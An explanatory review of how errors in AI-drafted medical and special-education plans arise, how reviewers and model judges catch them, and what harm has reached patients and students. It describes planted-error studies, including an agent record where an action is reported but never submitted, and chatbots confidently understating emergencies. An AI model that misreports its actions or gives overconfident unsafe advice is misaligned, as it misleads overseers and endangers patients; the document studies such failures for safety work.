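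Doctors offered faulty ChatGPT advice in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors offered unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That gap is an average over all six cases, so if the faulty advice lowered scores only in the three altered cases, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

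The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect help that the other doctors got from good advice, rather than damage from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that included a baseline without advice. Correct advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), and wrong advice reduced accuracy below the baseline.

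Experience helps reviewers catch errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
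|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An officer with a draft EHC plan can check it against what the therapist wrote, whereas rating an image is a matter of judgement. This should make it easier to resist a wrong draft, if the check is quick. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that showing the reasons for the output doesn't reliably help, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong recommendation more.

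### When reviewers ignore good advice

Reviewers can also make a plan worse by rejecting or overlooking something the model got right. Wu and colleagues tested 101 American generalist physicians on the NOHARM cases in a randomized trial. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Plans scored higher when the physicians had access to AI, although some never used it.

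The doctors who did use GPT-5.4 or another chat tool sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more wasn't associated with a better plan. They left many of GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions out of their written plans, though they might have mentioned some of them to a patient in person. Their plans still scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone. If the doctors had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors' plans and GPT-5.4's advice, so the doctors must have contributed useful actions that the model missed.

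Adding every suggestion would have worked in NOHARM, where GPT-5.4's advice was mostly good, but it would have been a bad policy in the Pakistani trial, where the advice on half the cases contained a planted error. How much a reviewer should trust a model depends on how often it is wrong, which the reviewer can rarely judge from the draft. A hospital that measured its own tool's error rate could at least tell its staff how often to expect errors.

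### What is known about teachers

No one seems to have published an experiment measuring how many planted errors teachers catch in draft IEPs. The closest evidence comes from Chen and Ou's study, in which two teachers accepted 64% of GPT-5.5's fields as written, but nobody knows how many of those fields were wrong.

The survey report by Laird and colleagues includes nothing on whether the 15% of special-education teachers who had AI write a full plan checked it afterwards.

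But in the same report, only 17% of teachers said that their training or information on AI had covered how to monitor and check its output, and the question's example was reviewing grades, not plans. Twenty-two percent said it had covered general risks such as bias and inaccuracy. Even training might not be enough, given how the doctors in Pakistan performed after 20 hours of it.

A school district could cheaply measure how often its teachers catch errors in a plan. It could take 40 old IEPs with the names removed, plant one error in each, such as a wrong reading score or a missing service, and ask teachers to review them under normal time pressure. Mixing in some unaltered plans would show how often teachers change things that were right.

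### Links to the source

A drafting tool with retrieval can link each statement to the sentence it came from. The reviewer can then compare two sentences instead of searching forty pages. Clinical tools with retrieval did best in NOHARM, though retrieval may not be the reason.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a checker needs to see the source. Ghafouri started with 193 correct records of an AI agent working in a simulated hospital system, for example looking up a potassium result and ordering a supplement. Ghafouri then made 416 copies with one planted error each and had six open models judge both the correct and faulty versions.

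The main score was the share of faulty versions a judge flagged minus the share of correct versions it flagged. The subtraction matters because a judge that flags everything catches every error. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) makes the same point and proposes giving credit only when a model classifies both versions correctly.

Judges that saw only the agent's final answer scored about zero. They flagged 56% of the correct versions and couldn't tell good work from bad. Showing them the agent's actions helped, and adding the data the hospital system had returned raised the score by another 0.39. The gain was 0.64 for misreported values, such as a wrong blood result, because the judges could check them against the data. An officer who reads only the finished plan is in much the same position as the judges who saw only the final answer.

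Adding the agent's own reasoning gave no overall benefit and made the judges worse at catching misreported values. This fits the finding that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice. A drafting tool should probably show reviewers the original sentence and leave out the model's explanation for what it wrote.

Someone still has to read the linked sentence, because it may not support the statement. Checking the links also won't reveal a service that the model left out.

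### Fixed rules

Ordinary software can catch some errors without a language model. It can compare each dose in the draft with the patient's record, reject a review date that falls before the treatment starts, or recalculate a percentage. A rule that blocks metformin when the latest eGFR is below 30 would have stopped the wrong instruction in the imaginary discharge plan.

Ghafouri compared a set of such rules with a majority vote of the six models:

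| Planted error | Caught by rules | Caught by a majority of models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Blood result ignored | 100% | 85% |
| Required blood test skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but never submitted | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
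| All 416 errors | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the models caught 97% of the errors. The rules worked consistently, but they could catch only the kinds of errors they were written for. None covered wrong codes, so the rules missed all of them.

The 97% is probably too high for real plans. The experiment included correct versions only if they had already passed the same rules, so the rules could not wrongly flag them. The tasks were also short, and the hospital system stored its data in structured fields. A rule can easily compare 2.5 mg with 5 mg, but a phrase like "regular access to speech and language support" is much harder to check.

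### Leaving a gap

A tool can instruct the model to write "not recorded" when the source documents lack a fact. Models can follow such instructions to some extent. Omar and colleagues found that a warning in the prompt reduced false elaborations. The choice of model also matters, because some leading models guess far more often than others when they can't answer correctly.

When a model leaves a gap instead of guessing, the reviewer knows exactly where to look. But Wu and colleagues point out that models cannot reliably signal the limits of their knowledge, so a field the model filled in isn't necessarily safe. A model that declines too readily can also leave out something the person needs. Gringras's patient with ten days of pills left got no schedule for reducing the dose, which would be dangerous if nobody added one.

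### Asking more than once

A model that invents a detail often invents a different one next time. Farquhar and colleagues use this in their method for detecting confabulations, which samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and measures how spread out the groups are. If a share $p_i$ of the answers falls into group $i$, the *semantic entropy* is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

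Suppose a tool drafts the imaginary discharge plan ten times. The diabetes appointment is on 20 March in four drafts, 27 March in three and 2 April in three, which gives an entropy of about 1.09, so the tool should flag the date. If all ten drafts tell the man to continue metformin, the entropy is zero and the tool misses the error, because repetition only reveals mistakes that vary between drafts.

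The same limit applies to a model that checks drafts. Fox and colleagues gave model judges pairs of clinical notes, one with a planted error, and measured how often a judge rated the flawed note lower. Guessing would score 0.50. With their best prompt design, asking eight times instead of once raised the score from 0.90 to 0.94 for added or altered statements, and from 0.59 to only 0.63 for omissions. In Ghafouri's experiment, repeated judgements agreed 93% of the time, so asking again would presumably have repeated most wrong verdicts.

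### A second model as reviewer

A second reviewer helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose a model and a person each catch 60% of 1,000 bad drafts. Only 160 bad plans get through if their misses are unrelated, but if they miss the same ones, 400 get through, as many as with one reviewer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that health systems should therefore audit whether their clinicians and models fail on the same cases.

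Models often miss the same errors. When Ghafouri combined all six judges, the score rose only from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. Medical training didn't help. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, did worse than the general version and missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other judges caught all nine.

Wu and colleagues tested three ways of having models review medical advice: a model revised its own answer, a second model revised the first one's answer, or a final model combined several independent answers. Review did not always improve the results. Review by a different model beat self-review by an average of 2.6 percentage points, and teams of models from different developers did better than a single developer's models reviewing themselves. The strength of the final reviewer mattered more than using a different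 model or mixing developers, because a weak reviewer can make a good draft worse.

Omissions are the hardest errors for a model to catch. Across the eight judge designs Fox and colleagues tested, scores were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. A judge the team already used in its own evaluations scored 0.52. Their explanation is that a missing fact leaves no text to check, so a model asked whether anything is missing has nothing specific to examine.

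Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another version, which did everything in a single prompt, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both versions missed most of the notes with an omission. They failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere, for example when the examination section lost a finding that the conclusion still cited.

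The best judges may be able to do better than these numbers. The eight basic designs ran without reasoning before the answer, to keep costs realistic. Two of them did somewhat better with a model from another family, but even that model scored much lower on omissions than on added or altered statements.

False alarms also become a problem when errors are rare. If 5% of the agents' runs contained an error, 37% of the warnings from Ghafouri's best judge would be false. If only 1% did, about 75% of its warnings would be false, and busy staff would soon learn to dismiss them.

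Warnings can still help people who read them. In a follow-up to the Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training got advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with planted errors in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which of the two cues helped, or what happens when the light is green and the advice is wrong.

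### What guidance and law require

Official guidance nearly always calls for human review but seldom sets a standard for it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* finds that World Health Organization and US Food and Drug Administration documents call for human oversight of clinical AI, but such guidance rarely specifies where to place it or how to tell whether it works.

Guidance for schools and councils is similar. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce wants schools to tell families when AI helps to write an IEP, and the IEP team to make the final decisions. Blad reports that Georgia's guidance advises against any use of AI for high-stakes purposes such as IEPs. In England, Children and Families Newcastle promises to check AI text in EHC plans for accuracy, clarity, relevance and agreement with statutory guidance before using it. The list doesn't include completeness, although an officer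 who followed the statutory guidance should notice some kinds of gap.

The legal duty to review a plan comes mostly from the general rules for that kind of plan, such as IDEA, the 2014 Act and negligence law, which don't refer to AI. A school that issues an IEP without reading it therefore risks breaking the law whatever software it used. These duties determine who is to blame for a missed error, but they don't make errors easier to find.

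The most practical recommendations for schools come from the researchers Coleman and Waterfield. According to Blad, their framework includes a checklist for bias and asks teachers to make sure the plan reflects the pupil's data, mark the passages AI wrote and document their edits. A district could use these records to see what its teachers change, and an occasional second review would show errors they miss.

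### An order for checking one plan

Nobody seems to have tested a full checking procedure for generated plans, but the evidence supports doing the steps in a particular order. For the imaginary seven-year-old with a language disorder, a council officer could work like this:

1. **Inputs.** Before opening the draft, she confirms that every report is there, up to date and about the right child, and asks whether AI wrote any of them, because the later checks depend on these reports. While she has them open, she lists every need and service they mention.
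2. **Facts.** She compares each name, diagnosis, date and number of hours with its source. This is where she finds that the draft offers two hours of speech therapy when the therapist recommended one. If a statement has no source, she confirms it with someone or deletes it.
3. **Calculations.** She or the software recalculates totals and percentages, and checks that dates are in order and that different pages agree. This comes after the facts because a correct sum based on a wrong test score is still wrong.
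4. **Omissions.** She goes through her own list and ticks off what the draft contains. "Regular access" to therapy doesn't count as an hour a week.
5. **Fit to the person.** She asks whether each target and restriction follows from something in this child's file, or could have come from any plan for a child with the same diagnosis. The parents and the teacher can answer this better than she can.

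Writing the list before reading the draft matters because a fluent draft can shape what a reviewer looks for. The list also breaks the search for omissions into small checks, the same change that helped Fox and colleagues' models.

Before reading a model's treatment plan, a doctor could list the main actions she would take, then compare her list with the plan. Listing what the patient's records contain would not reveal a test that is missing from them because nobody has thought of it yet, and that may be the most dangerous omission. Any action that appears in only one of the two plans deserves a second look, whether it came from the doctor or the model.

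## What harm has reached patients and students?

Researchers have recorded little harm to people from AI-written advice, and almost none from a generated plan. In the clearest case involving a patient, a man poisoned himself after consulting ChatGPT about his diet. The clearest evidence on students is an experiment in which practising with a chatbot lowered their exam scores. Neither the man nor the students were following a plan that a professional had signed. The largest randomized trial with real patients found no significant effect on their health, but its software only checked plans that clinicians had written.

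### A ladder of evidence

Evidence of harm gets stronger the further someone has followed an error towards a person. The discharge plan that wrongly tells a man with failing kidneys to continue metformin could produce five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest:

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Potential harm | A pharmacist reads the draft and judges that the drug could make him seriously ill | Whether anyone would have acted on the draft |
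| Near miss | The hospital signs the plan, but the pharmacist refuses to supply the tablets | How often nobody notices |
| Single case | He takes the tablets and falls ill | Whether the tablets were the cause, and how common such cases are |
| Incident reports | Hospitals report 30 such cases in a year | How many cases went unreported, and how many plans there were in total |
| Controlled study of outcomes | Patients with AI-drafted plans need more emergency care than similar patients with doctors' plans | Harms too rare or too slow for the study to detect |

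Most of the alarming figures about treatment plans measure potential harm, because no patient followed the advice that specialists rated in NOHARM. The 67 harmful recommendations that reached Kenyan clinicians' final notes were more likely to affect patients, but the reviewers didn't measure whether they hurt anyone. The false diabetes diagnosis in London was a near miss, or very mild harm if an evening of worry counts as harm.

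A single well-documented case can show that a rare harm is possible, even when a controlled study would be likely to miss it. If a chatbot's advice poisoned one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 people would probably include no poisonings.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first didn't report taking any medicines or supplements. His very high chloride reading was false because the hospital's test counts large amounts of bromide as chloride. Within a day he was hallucinating, and after he tried to escape, the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range.

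As he recovered, the patient explained that he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by giving up chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after he left.

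The man's doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. From the timing, they think he used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It contained a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This result makes the man's account more believable, but it can't show what he read, because ChatGPT's answers vary and depend on earlier messages.

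ChatGPT may not have told him anything false. The case report suggests that the passage he read was probably about other uses of bromide, such as cleaning. A statement that bromide can replace chloride could be true of cleaning products and still be dangerous to someone planning a diet. In that case, the error was leaving out a warning not to eat bromide.

It is also unclear how much difference ChatGPT made. The man had decided on his own to give up chloride, and he might have found the same substitution on a chemistry website. The doctors argue that a medical expert would be very unlikely to mention sodium bromide to someone who wanted a salt substitute. That seems right, but without a chatbot he might not have asked an expert.

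The report appeared on 5 August 2025 in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. Asked about the case by Live Science, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Newer chatbots may have stopped making this mistake. In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question to four of them (*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*). None repeated the error, though Illingworth thought the answers left out important things. This was one person's informal test, so it doesn't rule out a bad answer to a differently worded question.

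### What incident reports can show

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes an abridged copy of the bromide case. Its title describes ChatGPT's reported suggestion as "leading to bromism and hospitalization". The original case report's title more cautiously describes the poisoning as "influenced by" AI. Anyone who counted incidents by their database titles would therefore treat the cause as more certain than the doctors did.

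A database like this can show that a kind of harm is possible and give developers examples to test, but it can't show how often the harm happens, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported or how many people got similar advice safely. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of about 40 million people a day using ChatGPT Health, its health service for consumers, soon after its launch in January 2026. If one in a million of them were harmed each day, that would be over 14,000 cases a year. A database built from journal articles and news stories would miss nearly all of them.

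Reported cases are also unlikely to be typical. Bromide poisoning is rare and leaves a strange pattern in blood tests, so the doctors had a reason to keep looking, and the patient eventually mentioned ChatGPT. If a generated plan leaves out a kidney test and the patient's kidneys get worse, the decline looks like the normal course of the disease, and nobody would have much reason to recheck the plan. Incident reports therefore probably undercount omissions even more than other errors.

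Hospital reporting systems have the same weakness, since a nurse can report an AI error only if she knows that AI wrote the text. Safety organizations can still notice a change in behaviour before anyone has measured it. Flashman reports in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* that people at workshops held by the charity Patient Safety Learning in October 2026 kept describing patients who ask chatbots about their symptoms. Some patients also use chatbots to criticize their doctors' treatment plans. This is a good reason for doctors to ask patients about chatbots, but it isn't evidence that the patients were harmed.

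### Did the studies measure health or decisions?

Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, followed patients after their visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI checking tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) then tested an almost identical tool in a randomized trial.

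Other researchers studied chatbots that talk to patients directly. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had a Google system interview patients in Boston before they saw a doctor. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked British adults to decide what to do about an imaginary illness. The Mount Sinai researchers tested ChatGPT Health without patients.

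| Study | Participants | What it measured | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Patients at 39,849 visits | Clinicians' errors, and whether patients felt better | Controlled study, partly of health |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 9,347 patients | Treatment failure within 14 days | Randomized trial of health |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 100 patients | Safety of the chats, diagnoses, ratings of plans | Potential harm and near misses |
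| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 members of the public | Decisions about written scenarios | Randomized trial of decisions |
| Mount Sinai | None (960 test runs) | The software's advice on urgency | Potential harm |

### Checking clinicians' plans in Nairobi

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship. As an officer fills in the electronic record, the tool, AI Consult, sends the notes to GPT-4o. A green mark means the model found no problem, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red alert means the model found a serious risk. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing but still makes every decision.

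In Korom and colleagues' study, physician reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The reduction in treatment errors amounts to about one avoided in every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that chance could explain. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which had an interest in a good result, but the physicians who rated the errors were independent.

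Patient safety reports included no case in which AI Consult's advice "actively caused harm", but that finding doesn't cover harm from a missing alert. If the tool showed a green mark beside a dangerous plan and the officer trusted it, the patient could be harmed without any bad advice to report.

In an earlier safety check, Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no unsafe responses. Physicians in the 2024 study of 16 Kenyan clinics found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of records. If Penda's true rate had been 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would have been about 0.03% ($0.922^{100}$). The two groups probably defined harm differently, although the tool may also have changed between the reviews.

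The randomized trial is stronger evidence. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have access to AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

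The adjustment may reverse the direction of the result because the two groups of officers worked in different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, the AI group had 329 patients and the control group had 24, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. With or without the adjustment, the trial doesn't show that AI Consult made patients healthier or sicker.

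The AI did improve officers' treatment plans. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts considered the plan appropriate were about 70% higher if the officer had AI. Better plans may not have improved patients' health because about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure anyway. Officers also seem to have ignored a lot of good advice. Experts considered 91.8% of 1,000 red-alert responses safe and appropriate, but judged officers' decisions about whether to follow them unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

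The experts rated 42 of the 1,000 responses as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, which is evidence of potential harm. During the trial, 27 patients went into hospital and six died, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the software. Even if they judged every case correctly, the true rate of serious harm in the AI group could have been as high as about one patient in 1,560 (using the $3/n$ rule for zero events). At Penda, which has more than 1,000 visits a day, that rate would mean over four seriously harmed patients a week. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

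The trial also could not detect slower harms. Fourteen days is long enough to see whether an infection clears up, but too short to see whether a badly chosen blood-pressure drug damages someone's kidneys. The trial did not include patients who needed emergency treatment, whom a wrong plan could hurt most quickly.

Individual patients can benefit even if the average doesn't change. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, heard a whooshing sound in a baby's heart and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. Njeri believes she would have sent the child home without AI Consult. Like the bromide case, this is a single case without a comparison, so nobody can know what would have happened without the software.

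These results may not apply to plans that a model drafts. At Penda, the officer decided first and the model then checked the decision for mistakes. A doctor who starts from a model's draft has to find the model's mistakes, which reviewers did badly when researchers planted errors.

### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

AMIE, the system that Brodeur and colleagues tested, comes closer to doing a doctor's work. It asked patients about their symptoms by text chat up to five days before an urgent-care appointment, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched each of the 100 chats live and could stop it if the patient seemed in danger, but none needed stopping.

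The supervising physicians spoke up three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another made clear when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third case, AMIE had told a patient that an operation was still to come when it had already happened. Models make this kind of timeline error with medical records, and here it was at most a near miss because the physician corrected it immediately. If the mistake had gone into a care plan, staff might have told the patient to prepare for surgery.

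AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who went on to see their doctor. Three physicians compared AMIE's treatment plans with the doctors' plans without being told who wrote each one. They found no significant difference in safety, but the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

Neither the patients nor their doctors saw AMIE's treatment plans, so those plans could not have harmed anyone. The study had no control group and left out pregnant patients, mental-health problems and emergencies. With 100 chats, the true rate of conversations that needed stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The result also depended on a physician watching each patient, and doing this routinely in a clinic would remove much of the saving.

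### Chatbots without a clinician

When people use a chatbot at home, no clinician sees the advice before they act on it. Bean and colleagues tested this kind of use by giving each participant a scenario, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The participant had to name possible conditions and choose one of five options, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which are now old models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a web search.

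On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the whole scenario. Participants who used them did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Participants with a chatbot chose the right course of action no more than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

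In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, participants left important details out of their first message. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of all conversations, but participants often didn't include it in their answers. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

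This experiment measured decisions about imaginary symptoms, such as a headache, so wrong decisions didn't hurt anyone. People in real pain might describe it better or ask more questions. The control group also made many bad choices without a chatbot. The results are good evidence that access to these chatbots didn't help people choose the right care, but not that it led them to choose worse care than a web search would have.

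The researchers who tested ChatGPT Health wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or whether a friend played down the symptoms. Mount Sinai reports that ChatGPT Health rated more than half of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting. Its suicide-crisis alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when someone described how they planned to hurt themselves.

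In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) show that the published error rate of 51.6% for emergencies comes from only four of the 60 cases. These four, two about asthma and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes, were the only ones with "emergency department now" as the single correct answer. Each had 16 versions, so the rate is 33 wrong answers out of 64. On the basic version of each case, ChatGPT Health got one of the four wrong.

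The format of the test also affected the results. The original test used software rather than patients, and its prompt required an answer of one of four letters and banned clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the four basic cases on six other models. With the original prompt, 17% of the answers were not urgent enough, compared with 50% when the models answered a patient-style message in their own words. All the free-text errors were advice to get care the same day, which the scorers had to count as "within 24–48 hours".

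A patient with severe asthma who sees a doctor that afternoon is in much less danger than one who waits two days, so the 50% overstates the potential harm. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in their region, and their results don't justify its advice in the asthma case. The 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health underrates emergencies in general, but it is a good reason to test many more of them in ordinary conversations.

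In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots judged 112 written cases and stated how confident they were. They underrated the urgency of an emergency 23 times, each time with high confidence. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of all answers, so their stated confidence was almost useless as a warning of error.

### Students who practised with a chatbot

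The best-known evidence of harm to students comes from a randomized experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, published in *PNAS* in 2025. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes three groups. One practised with GPT Base, a plain GPT-4 chat window, and another with GPT Tutor, which had instructions from teachers to give hints rather than answers. The third had no AI. All three then took an exam without help.

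During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% better than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% better. On the exam, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than the group without AI, while the GPT Tutor group did about the same. These exam results come from real students in a controlled study, so the lost learning is observed harm.

The cause is less clear. GPT-4 answered only about half of the practice problems correctly. According to The Hechinger Report, its method was wrong 42% of the time and its arithmetic 8% of the time. A wrong method is a logical error, and it may harm a student more than wrong arithmetic because the student could use it again on the next problem. But students could also have learned less because the chatbot did their work for them. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most of the GPT Base group asked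 for the answer and copied it, including when it was wrong.

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both respects, because the researchers also gave it the correct solutions. The experiment therefore tested only two of the four possible combinations:

| | Help is mostly right | Help is often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives answers** | Not tested | GPT Base: exam scores 17% lower |
| **Gives hints** | GPT Tutor: about the same as no AI | Not tested |

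The researchers think the main cause was that students used the chatbot as a crutch, and what students typed supports this. A student who copies an answer without reading the method is unlikely to learn a wrong method, but could still do badly on the exam because they got no practice. A student who studies every step is more likely to pick up GPT-4's mistakes and could do badly for that reason.

Other evidence suggests that giving students answers harms their learning. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) cites three studies for the finding that students often ask plain chatbots for answers, skip the effort that learning requires and learn less. A November 2026 Stanford review, covered by Education Week, found that students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, although neither use helped consistently. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers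 in the review (about 3%) could test cause and effect.

AI help can also improve learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. Gains from help written by human tutors did not differ significantly from gains from ChatGPT's help.

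*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports similar results from a British classroom trial of Google's LearnLM. In the trial, 95.4% of students tutored by LearnLM resolved their misconception, compared with 94.9% of those with a human tutor and 86.8% of those given a prewritten hint. Human tutors checked LearnLM's messages, which contained very few factual errors, so the trial can't show what an unsupervised tutor would do or how much damage a wrong message causes.

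To measure that damage, researchers would have to plant errors in a tutor's explanations, as others have done with advice to doctors. One group of students would get correct hints, another would get the same hints with a wrong step in some of them, and both would take the same exam. None of these experiments did this. Doing it with pupils preparing for real exams would raise an ethical problem unless the researchers corrected the errors afterwards.

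*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examines AI feedback on statistics exams and separates errors that students can easily notice from convincing ones that teach them something wrong. In one case, the model's feedback mentioned birds and fish when the question was about dog and cat owners. A student would probably notice that and waste a little time, and might even understand the problem better after working out what was wrong. A fluent but mistaken explanation of when to use a correlation coefficient is harder to spot. The paper evaluated the feedback but didn't test whether students learned the mistakes, so the harm it describes is only potential.

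The balance between the two causes has probably changed since GPT-4. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so students should run into fewer wrong methods. But a chatbot that is always right is even more tempting to copy from, and students who copy still miss the practice.

### Has an AI-written plan cost a pupil anything?

No court, hearing officer or tribunal seems to have published a ruling on whether an AI-written IEP or EHC plan harmed a child. No study seems to compare outcomes for pupils with and without such plans. The main harm to look for would be lost provision. If the imaginary seven-year-old's plan leaves out her weekly hour of speech therapy and nobody notices for a school year, she loses about 38 hours.

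The absence of rulings is weak evidence that AI-written plans are safe. A family that challenges a plan usually argues that it lacks a service the child needs, and can win without knowing what software produced it. Schools and councils may also correct the plan before a hearing. In England, the special-needs tribunal doesn't routinely publish its decisions, and it decides what the plan should contain, not how a mistake got into it. In the United States, a hearing officer can order extra teaching to make up for lost services. Such an order would record the harm but might not mention AI.

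Families can't raise the issue if they don't know a model wrote the draft. A rule requiring schools to tell them, like Ohio's guidance, would make cases easier to find. It might also lead people to blame AI for mistakes an officer would have made anyway, so researchers would still need to compare AI-drafted plans with others.

A good way to measure harm in such a comparison would be to give all the pupils the same independent reading test, and to compare the hours of therapy each child received with the hours the therapist recommended. Progress towards the goals in the plan would be a bad measure, because more pupils would reach their reading targets if a model set very low ones.
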